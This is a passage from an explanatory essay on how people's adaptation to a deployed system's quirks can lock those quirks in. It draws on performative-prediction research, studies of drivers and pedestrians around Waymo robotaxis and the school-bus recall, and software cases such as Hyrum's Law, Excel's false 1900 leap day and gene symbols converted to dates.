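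In this example, drivers' adaptation has made correcting the quirk more dangerous than it was at launch. The quirk becomes locked in if the company decides the improvement isn't worth a few dangerous months. Brown and colleagues' guarantee for retraining doesn't apply here, because drivers' eventual response jumps at one half.

Their condition also doesn't cover adaptations that sustain one another, as the adopters' choices do in Arthur's model. If a city has retimed its signals around hesitant cars and drivers have adjusted to the signals, keeping a corrected model in place may not restore the old behavior. Memory alone could then lock in a quirk, but only because it doesn't fade.

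### What pulls a model away from its past

Data usually also reflect something that the model doesn't control. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) calls this a stable signal and shows that it can eventually determine what the model learns, even if it is weak. Suppose a video's clicks depend 90 percent on how prominently a platform's model displays it and 10 percent on its quality. Each retraining then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the platform's first ranking, however arbitrary, gradually loses its influence. After 22 rounds, about a tenth of the original error is left.

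If the feedback is stronger than one for one, the initial error grows with each round unless the developer restrains it. The developer can do this with regularization, which here means a penalty on large forecasts, or by rescaling the forecasts after each round. For example, with a feedback strength of 2, a penalty weight of 3 halves the distance to a fixed point in every round. If the feedback is positive and the same for every item, both methods recover the stable signal's ranking of the items, but not the correct size of the forecasts. A platform that only needs to rank videos could still use these forecasts, but a lender that sets interest rates would need the correct size.

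Hardt also shows that a developer can estimate the strength of the feedback from two successive retrainings. The lender's first two moves were 0.2 and 0.04, and their ratio, 0.2, equals the strength of the feedback. From that, the lender could calculate the optimum of 0.333 without ever deploying it. This method needs data from more than one model, and it assumes that customers' response is linear and doesn't change over time.

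The robotaxi with a threshold fails that test. Its forecast also stops changing once it reaches 0.4, so there are no further changes to compare. If a model learns only from its own output, as a language model might from model-written text, it stays exactly where it started under Hardt's equations. These results therefore weaken the case for lock-in most where outside information keeps arriving and people respond gradually.

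Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that heavy regularization can eliminate the meaningful stable points of the original problem. Hardt answers that the original stable point can be calculated from the regularized one, but this again requires knowing the form of the response.

Outside change can also free a model that would otherwise be stuck. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) considers data that shift partly in response to the model and partly for unrelated reasons. In the robotaxi example, suppose 30 percent of encounters are with newcomers who wait 80 percent of the time, however the car drives. Drivers as a whole then wait 52 percent of the time even while the car hesitates, and the next retraining raises the forecast above the threshold. If only 20 percent of encounters are with newcomers,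 drivers as a whole wait 48 percent of the time and the car remains stuck.

### Stable mixtures, and how many deployments they take

When feedback is strong, a stable model can be hard to find. Anagnostides and colleagues proved in January 2026 that finding one becomes computationally hard once ρ is just above 1, if the answer has to be correspondingly precise, even with squared error and a linear response. The problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. They also showed that a method that relies on retraining may need exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

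A developer can avoid this difficulty by using several models and picking one at random for each prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, February 2026) proves that such mixtures can be stable however people respond, even if their behavior jumps at a threshold. The models come from a "no-regret" learning method, one whose average error over time comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. An equal mixture of all the models the method has deployed is approximately stable, and the approximation improves as the method keeps running.

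The proof works because regret and stability involve nearly the same comparison. Both depend on whether some other model would have done better on the data that actually arrived. Retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round helps in the example where the outcome flips between 0 and 1, because the forecasts then approach one half. The mixture is stable and, in this case, also optimal.

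The same comparison explains why stability does not guarantee quality. The alternative model is evaluated on data that the deployed models produced, so the effect it would have had on the data is never counted. A robotaxi that always forecasts 0.4 has no regret, because no other fixed forecast would have done better on the recordings of its own hesitant driving. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest performative risk of any. Their extension of the theorem to environments with memory has the same limitation. It rules out regret only on data from the history that occurred, and a different history might have produced better data.

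Their first method could require a great many deployments. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) reduced the number to roughly *d* log(1/ε), where *d* is the number of parameters and ε now stands for the error allowed. Each deployment shows which way the model should move to fit the data it has produced, and the method discards the part of the remaining search space that lies the other way. At the end, it calculates how often to use each model it has tried.

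Ignoring constants and smaller factors, the new method needs about 70 deployments for ten parameters and an allowed error of 0.001. The earlier approach would need about a thousand if the loss is strongly convex and about a million if it is only convex. For small errors, no method can do much better than the new one in the worst case. When ρ is at most 1, the developer can also replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the settings.

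The September result requires a convex loss, which large neural networks generally don't have. The paper gives a nonconvex example in which every possible mixture misses stability by at least 0.25. The result also assumes an environment without memory. By this count, a language model with billions of parameters would need an impossible number of deployments. For now, the result is more useful for small models, such as a lender's scoring model, than for chatbots.

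### Measuring the response

All of these theorems take the distribution map D(θ) as given, and very little is known about what it looks like in practice. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and knew of nobody who had recorded such a map by deploying a series of models and collecting the resulting data. Doing so would be expensive and sometimes unethical, and it would cover only the models deployed. Perdomo and colleagues' experiments started from real credit records but simulated how applicants would respond, so the results can confirm how retraining behaves under an assumed response, but not how strongly borrowers react to a lender.

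Researchers can rarely tell from ordinary records whether a forecast influenced the outcome. If a lender always gives the same forecast to customers with the same history, it is hard to know whether a missed payment came from the history or from the interest rate that followed the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that randomizing some of the forecasts can separate the two effects, provided the lender also records its forecasts. If a school offers extra support to every student whose forecast falls below a cutoff, researchers can also compare students just above the cutoff with those just below it. This comparison measures the effect of the support near the cutoff, but not what would happen under a very different model.

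Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause with the actions available to it. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most performative power, while two firms offering interchangeable services have none because users can leave. A driver at a four-way stop can't choose which company's robotaxi to meet, so competition may protect other road users less than it protects passengers. A company could estimate its power over those drivers by making its cars more assertive in one district, leaving them unchanged in a similar one, and comparing how often drivers wait in each.

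## How have drivers, roads and public services adapted to self-driving cars?

The drivers in the robotaxi examples so far were invented, but real people have shared streets with self-driving cars for more than a decade. Early on, researchers used a model of pedestrians to predict that people would learn to push in front of the cars. Like the quirk at the four-way stop, this prediction depends on the car always giving way.

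### The crosswalk game

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares a crosswalk to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a car reach the crosswalk together, and each can go or wait. An economics blog post, *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), gives illustrative payoffs for a game of this kind. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first and the car's second.

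| | Car goes | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −5, −3 | 3, 1 |
| Pedestrian waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The pedestrian does better to wait if the car goes (1 versus −5) and to go if the car stops (3 versus 0). The same reasoning holds for the car, so the game has two stable outcomes, and in each one side goes first. Millard-Ball observes that the car goes first on most streets today, even where pedestrians have the right of way, because pedestrians have more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car that always stops leaves only the right-hand column, so the pedestrian goes every time.

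The pedestrian doesn't need to be certain that the car will stop. If the car goes with probability *q*, crossing is worth 3 − 8*q* on average and waiting is worth *q*, so crossing is the better choice whenever *q* is below one third. That threshold is much too high for a real street, because −5 understates the harm of being run over. With −500 instead, crossing is better only if *q* is below about 0.6 percent. Human drivers as a group may well go more often than that, while a fleet that runs the same cautious software could stay below the threshold.

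*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) extends the game to cyclists who meet both human drivers and self-driving cars. It assumes that cyclists can tell the two apart, which greatly affects when crossing is worth the risk. Suppose that one human driver in ten would fail to stop and the penalty is −500. A pedestrian who can't tell the cars apart should then cross only once about 94 percent of them are self-driving, but one who recognizes the sensors on the roof can cross in front of the first self-driving car to arrive.

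In Michieli and Badia's model, stopping is the self-driving car's best choice whatever the cyclist does, so cyclists ride straight across. Michieli and Badia then added a fine of 15 for crossing in front of a stopped car, raised the cyclist's payoff for yielding to a stopped car from 3 to 15, and made going more attractive to the car. With these changes, the outcome reversed, and cyclists yielded while cars went. A city that relied on the fine alone might not get this result, because a cyclist who paid it would still get 5 from riding across, compared with the original 3 for yielding.

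According to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball expected one of three outcomes: pedestrians might take over city centers, cities might hold them back with tickets and fences, or people might keep driving themselves because other road users would still be wary of a human driver. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compared riding in an automated car to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds.

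The game explains why people would exploit a car that always yields, but it doesn't produce lock-in. If the cars began failing to yield one time in twenty and every pedestrian knew it, they would all stop crossing in front of the cars the same day. The danger is to pedestrians who don't know about the change. With the penalty at −500, someone who expects a payoff of 3 from crossing would get about −22 on average.

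Designers could also keep people from learning that a self-driving car always yields. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a small self-driving vehicle that chose at random between full and half speed whenever its path and a pedestrian's were about to conflict. A game-theoretic model set the odds of slowing down, which usually rose as the two got closer but never reached certainty. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of the vehicle 20 times. Pedestrians went first in 57 percent of the 572 contested moments, and the vehicle went first in the rest.

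For safety, Soni and Fox limited the vehicle to 0.2 meters per second and made the pedestrians take tiny steps, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary traffic. They also didn't test a vehicle that always yields, which would have shown how much the randomness helped. The person on board made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said they had deliberately been testing this human operator and wouldn't otherwise have been so aggressive. Three cases are very few, but they fit Millard-Ball's prediction that people push harder when they are sure the vehicle will stop.

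### Cutting in front of a Waymo

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied real traffic in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*. They used recordings that Waymo has released to researchers, in which a car's sensors track every nearby vehicle for about nine seconds. They searched 25,906 of these scenes for human drivers who changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle, and measured the bumper-to-bumper gap when the driver began to cross into the new lane.

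| | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at similar speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers changing lanes left a gap about two meters shorter in front of Waymos than in front of other cars. The comparison covers thousands of lane changes, so chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the effect is small. In a random pair of lane changes, one in front of a Waymo and one in front of another car, the Waymo's gap would be smaller about 57 percent of the time. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car covers two meters in about a seventh of a second.

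The last row shows that the tightest squeezes were rarer in front of Waymos. If drivers were simply taking advantage of the cars, one might expect these squeezes to be more common too. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that a Waymo's reliable braking opens up space before a gap can get that small. Waymos may also keep a steadier distance from the car ahead than people do, so that the gaps vary less to begin with.

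Speed is another problem. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were typically going 6.9 kilometers an hour faster than the Waymo, compared with 3.8 for those who cut in front of a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues call this a higher closing speed and treat it as a sign that drivers expected to be accommodated. But a faster car ahead is pulling away, so it needs less room to merge safely. A time to collision could be calculated for only 61 of the 706 lane changes in front of Waymos. Matching the speed of the vehicle behind, as they did for the third row of the table, doesn't correct for the merging car's higher relative speed.

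There are also signs of measurement problems. For Waymos, the median of the smallest distance during the whole lane change is 12.10 meters, which is larger than the median gap at the moment of entry, even though a minimum over the whole maneuver shouldn't be larger than any value it includes. Half of the lane changes lasted 0.6 seconds or less, barely above the 0.5-second cutoff for counting as a lane change, so the detector may have caught only part of many maneuvers.

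Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe drivers' intentions. They also couldn't separate drivers' choices from the Waymo's own tendency to hang back. Some drivers may knowingly exploit the car, while others may have learned that it brakes smoothly and adjusted their sense of what is safe. Either would count as adaptation only if drivers used to leave Waymos more room, and the study doesn't compare earlier recordings with later ones. Waymo's researchers described the dataset in 2021, so it also can't show how drivers responded when the company changed its cars' driving style in 2025.

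Alhuraish and colleagues advise that a self-driving car keep at least two more meters in reserve when a driver might merge from the next lane. That would protect passengers, but if drivers cut in because there is room, leaving more room would lead more of them to do so. The next set of recordings would then seem to justify an even larger reserve. Retraining can similarly settle on a forecast of hesitation that came true because of hesitant driving. The researchers also ask whether regulators should let self-driving cars vary their behavior a little so that other drivers can't rely on it.

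### Experiments with a pretend self-driving car

Unlike the Waymo recordings, an experiment can hold the car's behavior constant. In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) invited 18 people to a quiet road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands, where they encountered a test car that a professional driver always drove by hand. To make the car look self-driving in some runs, it carried a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel. As the car approached a junction, participants lowered a hand at the last moment they would still have pulled out in front of it. They were willing to pull out later, when the car was closer, if it looked self-driving.

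Since the test car drove in much the same way throughout, the participants were responding to a reputation. Good news about the technology strengthened the effect. Among participants who heard it, the average gap they accepted fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, and after overtaking they merged back 1.3 seconds ahead of the car instead of 1.7. Bad news made no clear difference. A reputation can persist after the behavior changes, so drivers who have only heard that robotaxis are timid could be slower to notice a change than those who meet them every day.

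The experiment had only 18 participants, and they never pulled out at the junction. The effect also appeared only when the other car would have to react. When participants were following the test car, and so were responsible for the distance themselves, they kept the same distance whichever kind of car they thought it was. Alhuraish and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence of closer following, which it didn't find, though other field tests did. In a US test by Rahmati and colleagues, nine drivers followed an automated car more closely than a human-driven one. In a Chinese test with ten drivers, those who believed in the technology followed an automated car more closely, while skeptics kept further back.

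*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) found that people were about as willing to overtake in front of an oncoming car they thought was automated as in front of one they thought a person was driving. In a driving simulator, 30 participants made 3,438 decisions about whether to overtake a slow car while another vehicle approached in the opposite lane. Software always drove the oncoming vehicle, but in half of the trials an experimenter pretended to drive it from a second, unconnected simulator.

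Mohammad and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found smaller gaps because researchers had told participants how the automated car would behave. This only partly explains the Dutch field test, where the difference appeared before participants heard any good or bad news, though they had seen a picture of the car and knew what to look for. The stakes may also matter, because a driver who misjudges an oncoming car risks a head-on crash, and few people would take that risk by relying on a computer to give way. Automotive Testing Technology International reported that in another simulator study, by Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, most motorists didn't change how they drove around automated vehicles and went by the size of the gap.

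None of these experiments lasted long enough to show a habit forming. The closest evidence comes from the Dutch test, where participants who had first slowed down behind the "automated" car merged back more closely after each successive encounter. Those who overtook it without slowing down showed no such trend. Changes over time are more complicated on real roads, because the share of automated vehicles changes along with people's experience of them. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator experiment with 63 drivers, distinguishes two ways in which a growing share of automated trucks could alter people's safety margins. Drivers might follow in the same way but find themselves behind different vehicles, or they might change how they follow, which is the only one of the two that is an adaptation they would have to unlearn.

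### Who adapted to whom?

Makers were already changing self-driving cars to drive more like people while researchers were asking whether people would adapt to cautious cars. *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you* (Groden, 2015) reports that human drivers had rear-ended Google's prototypes in 12 of the cars' 16 minor accidents. The prototypes braked for small threats and stopped completely at every stop sign, which the drivers behind them didn't expect. Chris Urmson, who led the project, called them "a little more cautious than they need to be". Google taught them to creep forward at junctions, as people do to signal their intentions, and to edge over a double yellow line to pass a parked car.

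These early accidents suggest that the drivers hadn't adapted. They still expected a Google car to drive as a person would, and hit it when it didn't. If they had learned to leave more room behind it, there would have been fewer accidents even with the same software, and Google would have had less reason to change the software.

Google's project later became Waymo, and its cars were still known for being timid ten years after those accidents. But in June 2025 the San Francisco news site SFist reported that Waymos now started rolling forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the crosswalk, as impatient human drivers do. David Margines, a product manager at Waymo, argued that an assertive car is easier to predict because it does what people expect of other drivers. The company said, based on its data, that the new style was also safer.

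In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, another Waymo manager, said the change was necessary to expand the service in a city as busy as San Francisco. One passenger, who used to avoid taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck behind a furniture delivery for several minutes, told Bindley that the cars now drive as well as an Uber driver. Waymo could also update its fleet remotely and see the effects of timid driving clearly in slow trips and complaints about blocked streets. Other people had to unlearn what they had come to expect from the old behavior.

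One of them, Marc Schreiber, was walking in San Francisco when a waiting Waymo started to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. "I was taken off guard," he told Bindley, and he then thought somebody had made the software more aggressive. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It's Not Just Her* quotes Riley Rojas, an Austin driver who still expects the cars to yield. Rojas describes going first at stop signs even when a Waymo has the right of way, because its safety mechanisms will make it stop. Other Austin residents in the article thought the cars had become more aggressive, and one put the increase at 15 percent.

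If those residents are right, Rojas's habit has become riskier, although probably not by much. A car that takes its turn sooner can still brake when someone else goes first, so a driver who relies on the old behavior would usually be startled rather than hit. Waymo reported that over 100 million driverless miles, its cars had 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. That figure doesn't compare the old driving style with the new one, so the harm to people who had learned the old behavior is unknown. Waymo could estimate it by counting near misses at four-way stops before and after the update, and checking whether they rose more in neighborhoods where its cars had been common for years.

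The timid style clearly meets the first of the four criteria for lock-in, since its makers knew about it by 2015. They improved it in steps over the next ten years, and the cars' technical limits could explain most of the delay. Waiting is safer when a car can't reliably predict whether a pedestrian is about to step out, and taking its turn safely requires better prediction than yielding does. No maker seems to have kept the style because drivers like Rojas relied on it. Other drivers' adaptation eventually became a reason to remove it, because they slowed the cars down by cutting them off.

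### School buses in Austin

Public services can't adjust as casually as drivers can. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Waymo with nobody at the wheel drove past a bus's extended stop arm. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and the regulator thought there had probably been other cases.

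Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 incidents. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during the usual student pickup and drop-off times. Topka asked whether the company had done so or planned to, and whether it had a software fix.

Every affected car already had the new software when Waymo filed a recall on December 10, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

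It wasn't enough. The NTSB is examining further incidents in Austin on January 12 and January 14, 2026, the second involving a bus on a route for children with special needs. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped and sent a question to a remote worker, who wrongly answered no. Better software in the car would not have prevented that mistake. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another incident on March 25, when a Waymo passed a bus while children were getting on.

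On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, this time into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the regulator said that most of the known incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported that the repair was complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus ticket since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is somewhat encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and a violation doesn't always lead to a ticket.

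The fault has lasted more than a year since the regulator began investigating it, but nobody has built anything that depends on it. The school district's request was an adaptation of a kind, but if Waymo had agreed, the burden would have fallen on the company and its passengers, and the district could easily have withdrawn the request once the fault was fixed. Bus drivers could just as easily drop any precautions they might take, such as keeping children on board until a robotaxi has passed. People who protect themselves against a bad behavior lose very little when it disappears, unlike people who have learned to benefit from it. It is still unclear whether the school bus fault meets the second criterion, an available fix, and it doesn't meet the fourth.

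### Emergency crews and the San Francisco outage

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, quotes the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer.

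A queue like this grows quickly. If remote workers can answer ten requests a minute and fifteen arrive, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the last of them will wait another half an hour, perhaps in the middle of a junction. On a normal day with eight requests a minute, the same staff would have no lasting backlog, so the cars' habit of asking for help looks harmless. Human drivers don't all become unsure at the same moment and call the same office. Smith also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could depend on moving them in the right order.

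Smith adds that emergency crews in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are "effectively subsidizing" self-driving cars. The crews spend time dealing with stalled vehicles and learning how to handle them, and the companies don't pay for that time. A fire department that trains its crews to move a stopped robotaxi has adapted to the robotaxi's behavior. If the cars stopped getting stuck, the training would be useless, but the department would welcome the change. As with the timid driving style, the company bears only part of the burden.

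One of Smith's proposals would change the technical standard for what a self-driving car must do when it can't continue. Under the current wording, a car that stops in a live traffic lane may count as having reached an acceptable state. Smith would set a minimum that rules out stopping where a human driver wouldn't. Smith and Matt Wansley have also called for emergency plans that account for overloaded remote staff, lost communications and "mass dependence" on self-driving cars.

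Of the items on that list, mass dependence is the most likely to cause lock-in. Twice in 2026, Waymo dealt with a fault by restricting where its cars could go while it worked on a proper repair. For cars that might drive into flooded roads, it tightened weather limits and issued new maps, and every affected car had these changes by April 20, according to a notice from NHTSA. For cars that might enter closed construction zones at speed, it restricted freeway driving, according to a second NHTSA notice.

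Such restrictions are easy to impose while passengers have other ways to travel. If a city had replaced its night buses with robotaxis, taking the robotaxis off the road in heavy rain would strand people, and the city might press the company to keep driving with a known fault. That would meet the third criterion, because restricting the cars would have been easier before the buses were gone, and the fourth, because the fault would have stayed as a result of the city's dependence. This has not happened in San Francisco or Austin. The Austin school district was asking for less service.

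### Changes to the road itself

Road paint, concrete and roadside electronics last longer than habits, so roads are a natural place to look for lock-in. Most changes governments have made so far are planned enveloping, in Floridi's sense, and suit machines in general rather than the quirks of one company's software.

The 2023 edition of the American federal manual on road signs and markings added a part about automated vehicles. It suggests that road agencies consider making freeway lane lines at least six inches wide, where four inches would otherwise be enough. Wider lines are easier to follow for any camera and for a tired driver at night. Because paint wears off, an agency that changed its mind could return to narrower lines the next time it repainted.

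China went further in 2024, when its government chose 20 cities and groups of cities for pilot projects that link vehicles to roadside sensors and shared computing platforms. The equipment costs far more than paint, but it does not disadvantage cars that can drive without it. Lock-in would become a risk if cars depended on the equipment. Their makers would then need every new road to send the same signals, much as new railway track has to match the gauge of neighboring lines, and a poor choice of signal could last for decades.

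In Wuhan, Baidu's robotaxis have picked up passengers at fixed points instead of at any address. These points are more closely tailored to one service's limits than lane lines are, since a driverless car can't easily wave to a passenger or squeeze in beside a parked van. They are also the easiest change to reverse, because they exist mostly in the company's maps and passengers' habits.

Lanes reserved for automated vehicles would be harder to undo, at least where they have barriers, and they can change how people drive beside them. Soni and colleagues describe a Dutch simulator study in which human drivers joining the motorway accepted gaps up to 12.7 percent shorter when groups of automated vehicles had a lane to themselves. If a road agency later removed the lane, those drivers might need time to return to longer gaps.

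| Change | What it suits | How hard it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Wider lane lines | Cameras in general, and people | Easy, at the next repainting |
| Roadside sensors | Any vehicle that can receive the signals | Expensive, and harder once cars need them |
| Fixed pick-up points | One service's limits | Easy, with a new map |
| Reserved lanes | Automated vehicles that travel in groups | Easy with paint, hard with barriers |
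| Fences along sidewalks | Cars that always yield | Hard |

Only the last row would be a direct response to the behavior in the crosswalk game. Millard-Ball mentions fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter policing as ways to keep traffic moving if pedestrians learn to step out at will, and Michieli and Badia also suggest barriers. A city that fenced its sidewalks for this reason would be building around a quirk that Waymo could already reduce with a software update. Once the cars became more assertive, the fences would have no purpose, but pedestrians would still have to walk around them. Removing them would take public money and a city decision, and by then drivers might be used to the faster streets and object.

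## What does it cost to change or retire software that others have built on?

Programmers have built on one another's software for far longer than drivers have shared roads with robotaxis, and they have left better records of what happened when that software changed. Often a change that the documentation allowed broke programs elsewhere. Google's book on software engineering treats this as a dominant factor in changing any software over time. The pattern is known as Hyrum's Law. With enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behavior of an API (the interface through which one program calls another), whatever its developers promised.

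### An order that nobody promised

Many programs store items in a hash table, which makes them quick to find. The table has numbered slots, and a formula gives each item its slot. Suppose the formula divides the number of letters in a customer's name by the number of slots and takes the remainder. With five slots, Roberto goes into slot 2, Ann into slot 3 and Lucy into slot 4, so a program that lists the customers slot by slot prints Roberto, Ann, Lucy every time. If the table's developers later give it eight slots, Roberto moves to slot 7 and the list becomes Ann, Lucy, Roberto. The documentation never guaranteed either order, but a program that works only if Roberto comes first now fails.

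Java's developers warned programmers not to rely on the order of its hash tables. But the order stayed the same for years at a time, and people came to depend on it, mostly by accident. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* (2021), a first-hand account of updating Java across a large company's code, describes tests that passed only because one of them always ran first and set things up for the rest. When Java 7 changed the order, the developers of JUnit, a tool for running such tests, made the Java 6 order official rather than ask users to repair their tests.

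Python's developers also made an accidental behavior official. In version 3.6, dictionaries happened to keep items in the order they were added. Guido van Rossum, who created the language, ruled in *Guarantee ordered dict literals in v3.7?* (van Rossum, 2017) that this should be guaranteed. This made the quirk part of the specification, but left developers somewhat less free to improve the software later. Developers can instead vary the order on purpose so that nobody can rely on it, and *Fighting Hyrum's Law in LLVM* (2026) surveys ways of doing this in a compiler. Even that isn't foolproof, since Google's engineers found code that used a shuffled order as a crude source of random numbers.

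This kind of dependence can delay improvements. Abseil's *Performance Tip of the Week #93* describes how Google's engineers introduced a fast hash function and said in a comment that they would change it from time to time. Other teams' tests and production systems came to rely on its exact results anyway, which blocked work on its speed and quality.

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, had to undo a change for a similar reason. On January 30, 2023, it updated the software that packs source code for download. The files inside each package were identical, but slightly different compression changed the package's checksum, a short code that reveals whether a file has changed. GitHub's *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* explains that many projects recorded these checksums and compared them with each new download. The new packages failed the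 comparison. Schwartz (2023) reports in *Stability of git-archive, breaking (?) the Github universe, and a possible solution*, a message to the developers of the underlying tool, that GitHub had reversed the change by that evening. Users' reliance on the old checksums clearly mattered, but Schwartz also blames the lack of warning, so users might have accepted the same change with a few months' notice.

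### Excel's extra day

Excel has kept a known error for about forty years. It stores each date as a number of days, where 1 is January 1, 1900, and 60 is February 29, 1900. That day never existed, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so every later date has a number that is one too high.

The extra day came from Lotus 1-2-3, a spreadsheet that went on sale in 1983, according to Windows Central. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that the assumption made it easier for Lotus to handle leap years and did almost no harm. Microsoft used the same numbering in Excel so people could move their worksheets from Lotus.

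Microsoft accepts that it could remove the nonexistent February 29, 1900 from Excel, but thinks the disadvantages outweigh the advantages. Almost all dates in existing worksheets would shift by one day, and people would have to find and repair the formulas that use them. Excel's date numbers would also no longer match those in other programs. If the day stays, the only fault is that Excel gives the wrong day of the week for the 59 real dates from January 1 to February 28, 1900, which few people use.

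Microsoft even had a date system without the flaw, because Excel for the Mac used to count from January 1, 1904. According to Microsoft's *Differences between the 1900 and the 1904 date system in Excel*, Excel for the Mac now uses the 1900 system by default. The reason is probably that worksheets are easier to share when everyone uses the same one.

The false leap day meets all four criteria for lock-in. Microsoft knows about it and could fix it, Lotus could easily have avoided it before launch, and Microsoft keeps it because people have built so much on it. Correcting it would cause more trouble than it would prevent. The error is nearly harmless, which is partly why it became locked in so easily.

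### Genes that turned into dates

Another Excel behavior did much more damage. It converts text that looks like a date into a date, so the gene symbol SEPT2 becomes 2-Sep and MARCH1 becomes 1-Mar. Researchers described the problem in 2004. Twelve years later, *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reported such errors in about a fifth of the papers that came with Excel gene lists, in a sample from 18 journals.

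Their warning got a lot of attention and changed very little. Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021), in *Gene name errors*, screened genomics papers published from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 of the 11,117 that had such lists, or 30.9 percent. The share was 30.1 percent in the first year and 31.4 percent in the last. Their total is higher than the earlier one partly because they also counted genes that had turned into five-digit numbers. If Excel reads SEPT2 as September 2, 2006, and someone then formats the column as numbers, the gene becomes 38962. (It would be 38961 without the false leap day.)

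HGNC, the committee that assigns official symbols to human genes, first tried to teach researchers to change Excel's settings so that it would not convert gene symbols to dates. HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020) explains that it could not reach everyone who lists genes in a spreadsheet. The committee then asked scientists who worked on the affected genes about new symbols and got mixed answers. After several rounds of discussion, it changed the symbols during 2019 and published the changes in August 2020. SEPT1, for example, became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1. Bruford, Braschi and colleagues (2022) put the number of renamed genes at 27 in *The importance of being the HGNC*.

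In Floridi's terms, geneticists enveloped Excel by changing their data to suit it. They could have used other software, such as LibreOffice, a free alternative that left gene symbols unchanged when Abeysooriya and colleagues tested it. In October 2023, Microsoft broadly released a setting that turns the conversion off, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). But Excel still converts by default, according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, so the setting doesn't protect researchers who don't know about it.

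Excel's default date conversion probably isn't a case of lock-in, because it may survive by being useful to the many people who type dates. Geneticists have still adapted to it in a lasting way. The naming committee now treats stable symbols as a priority and is unlikely to restore the old ones, even if Microsoft changes the default tomorrow. Anyone who looks up SEPTIN1 in older papers will also have to search for SEPT1. The renaming covered only a few species, and Abeysooriya and colleagues found 1,544 gene names, from 104 groups of organisms, that Excel still turned into dates.

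### Why Chrome sends the name Mozilla

When a browser requests a web page, it sends the site a line of text, called the user-agent string, that identifies the browser. According to WebAIM's *History of the browser user-agent string*, an early browser called Mosaic sent its own name, and its newer rival Netscape sent the name Mozilla. Netscape could display frames, which split a page into panes, but Mosaic could not. So site owners began checking the string and sending pages with frames only to browsers that identified themselves as Mozilla.

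The check made sense until other browsers could display frames. Microsoft's first Internet Explorer sent its own name and got the plain pages, which made it look worse than it was. As *User Agents of Change* recounts, the next version sent "Mozilla/1.22 (compatible; MSIE 2.0; Windows 3.1)" and got the full pages. Mozilla's developers later conceded in *user agent strings* that Microsoft had no other way to show its users many pages properly.

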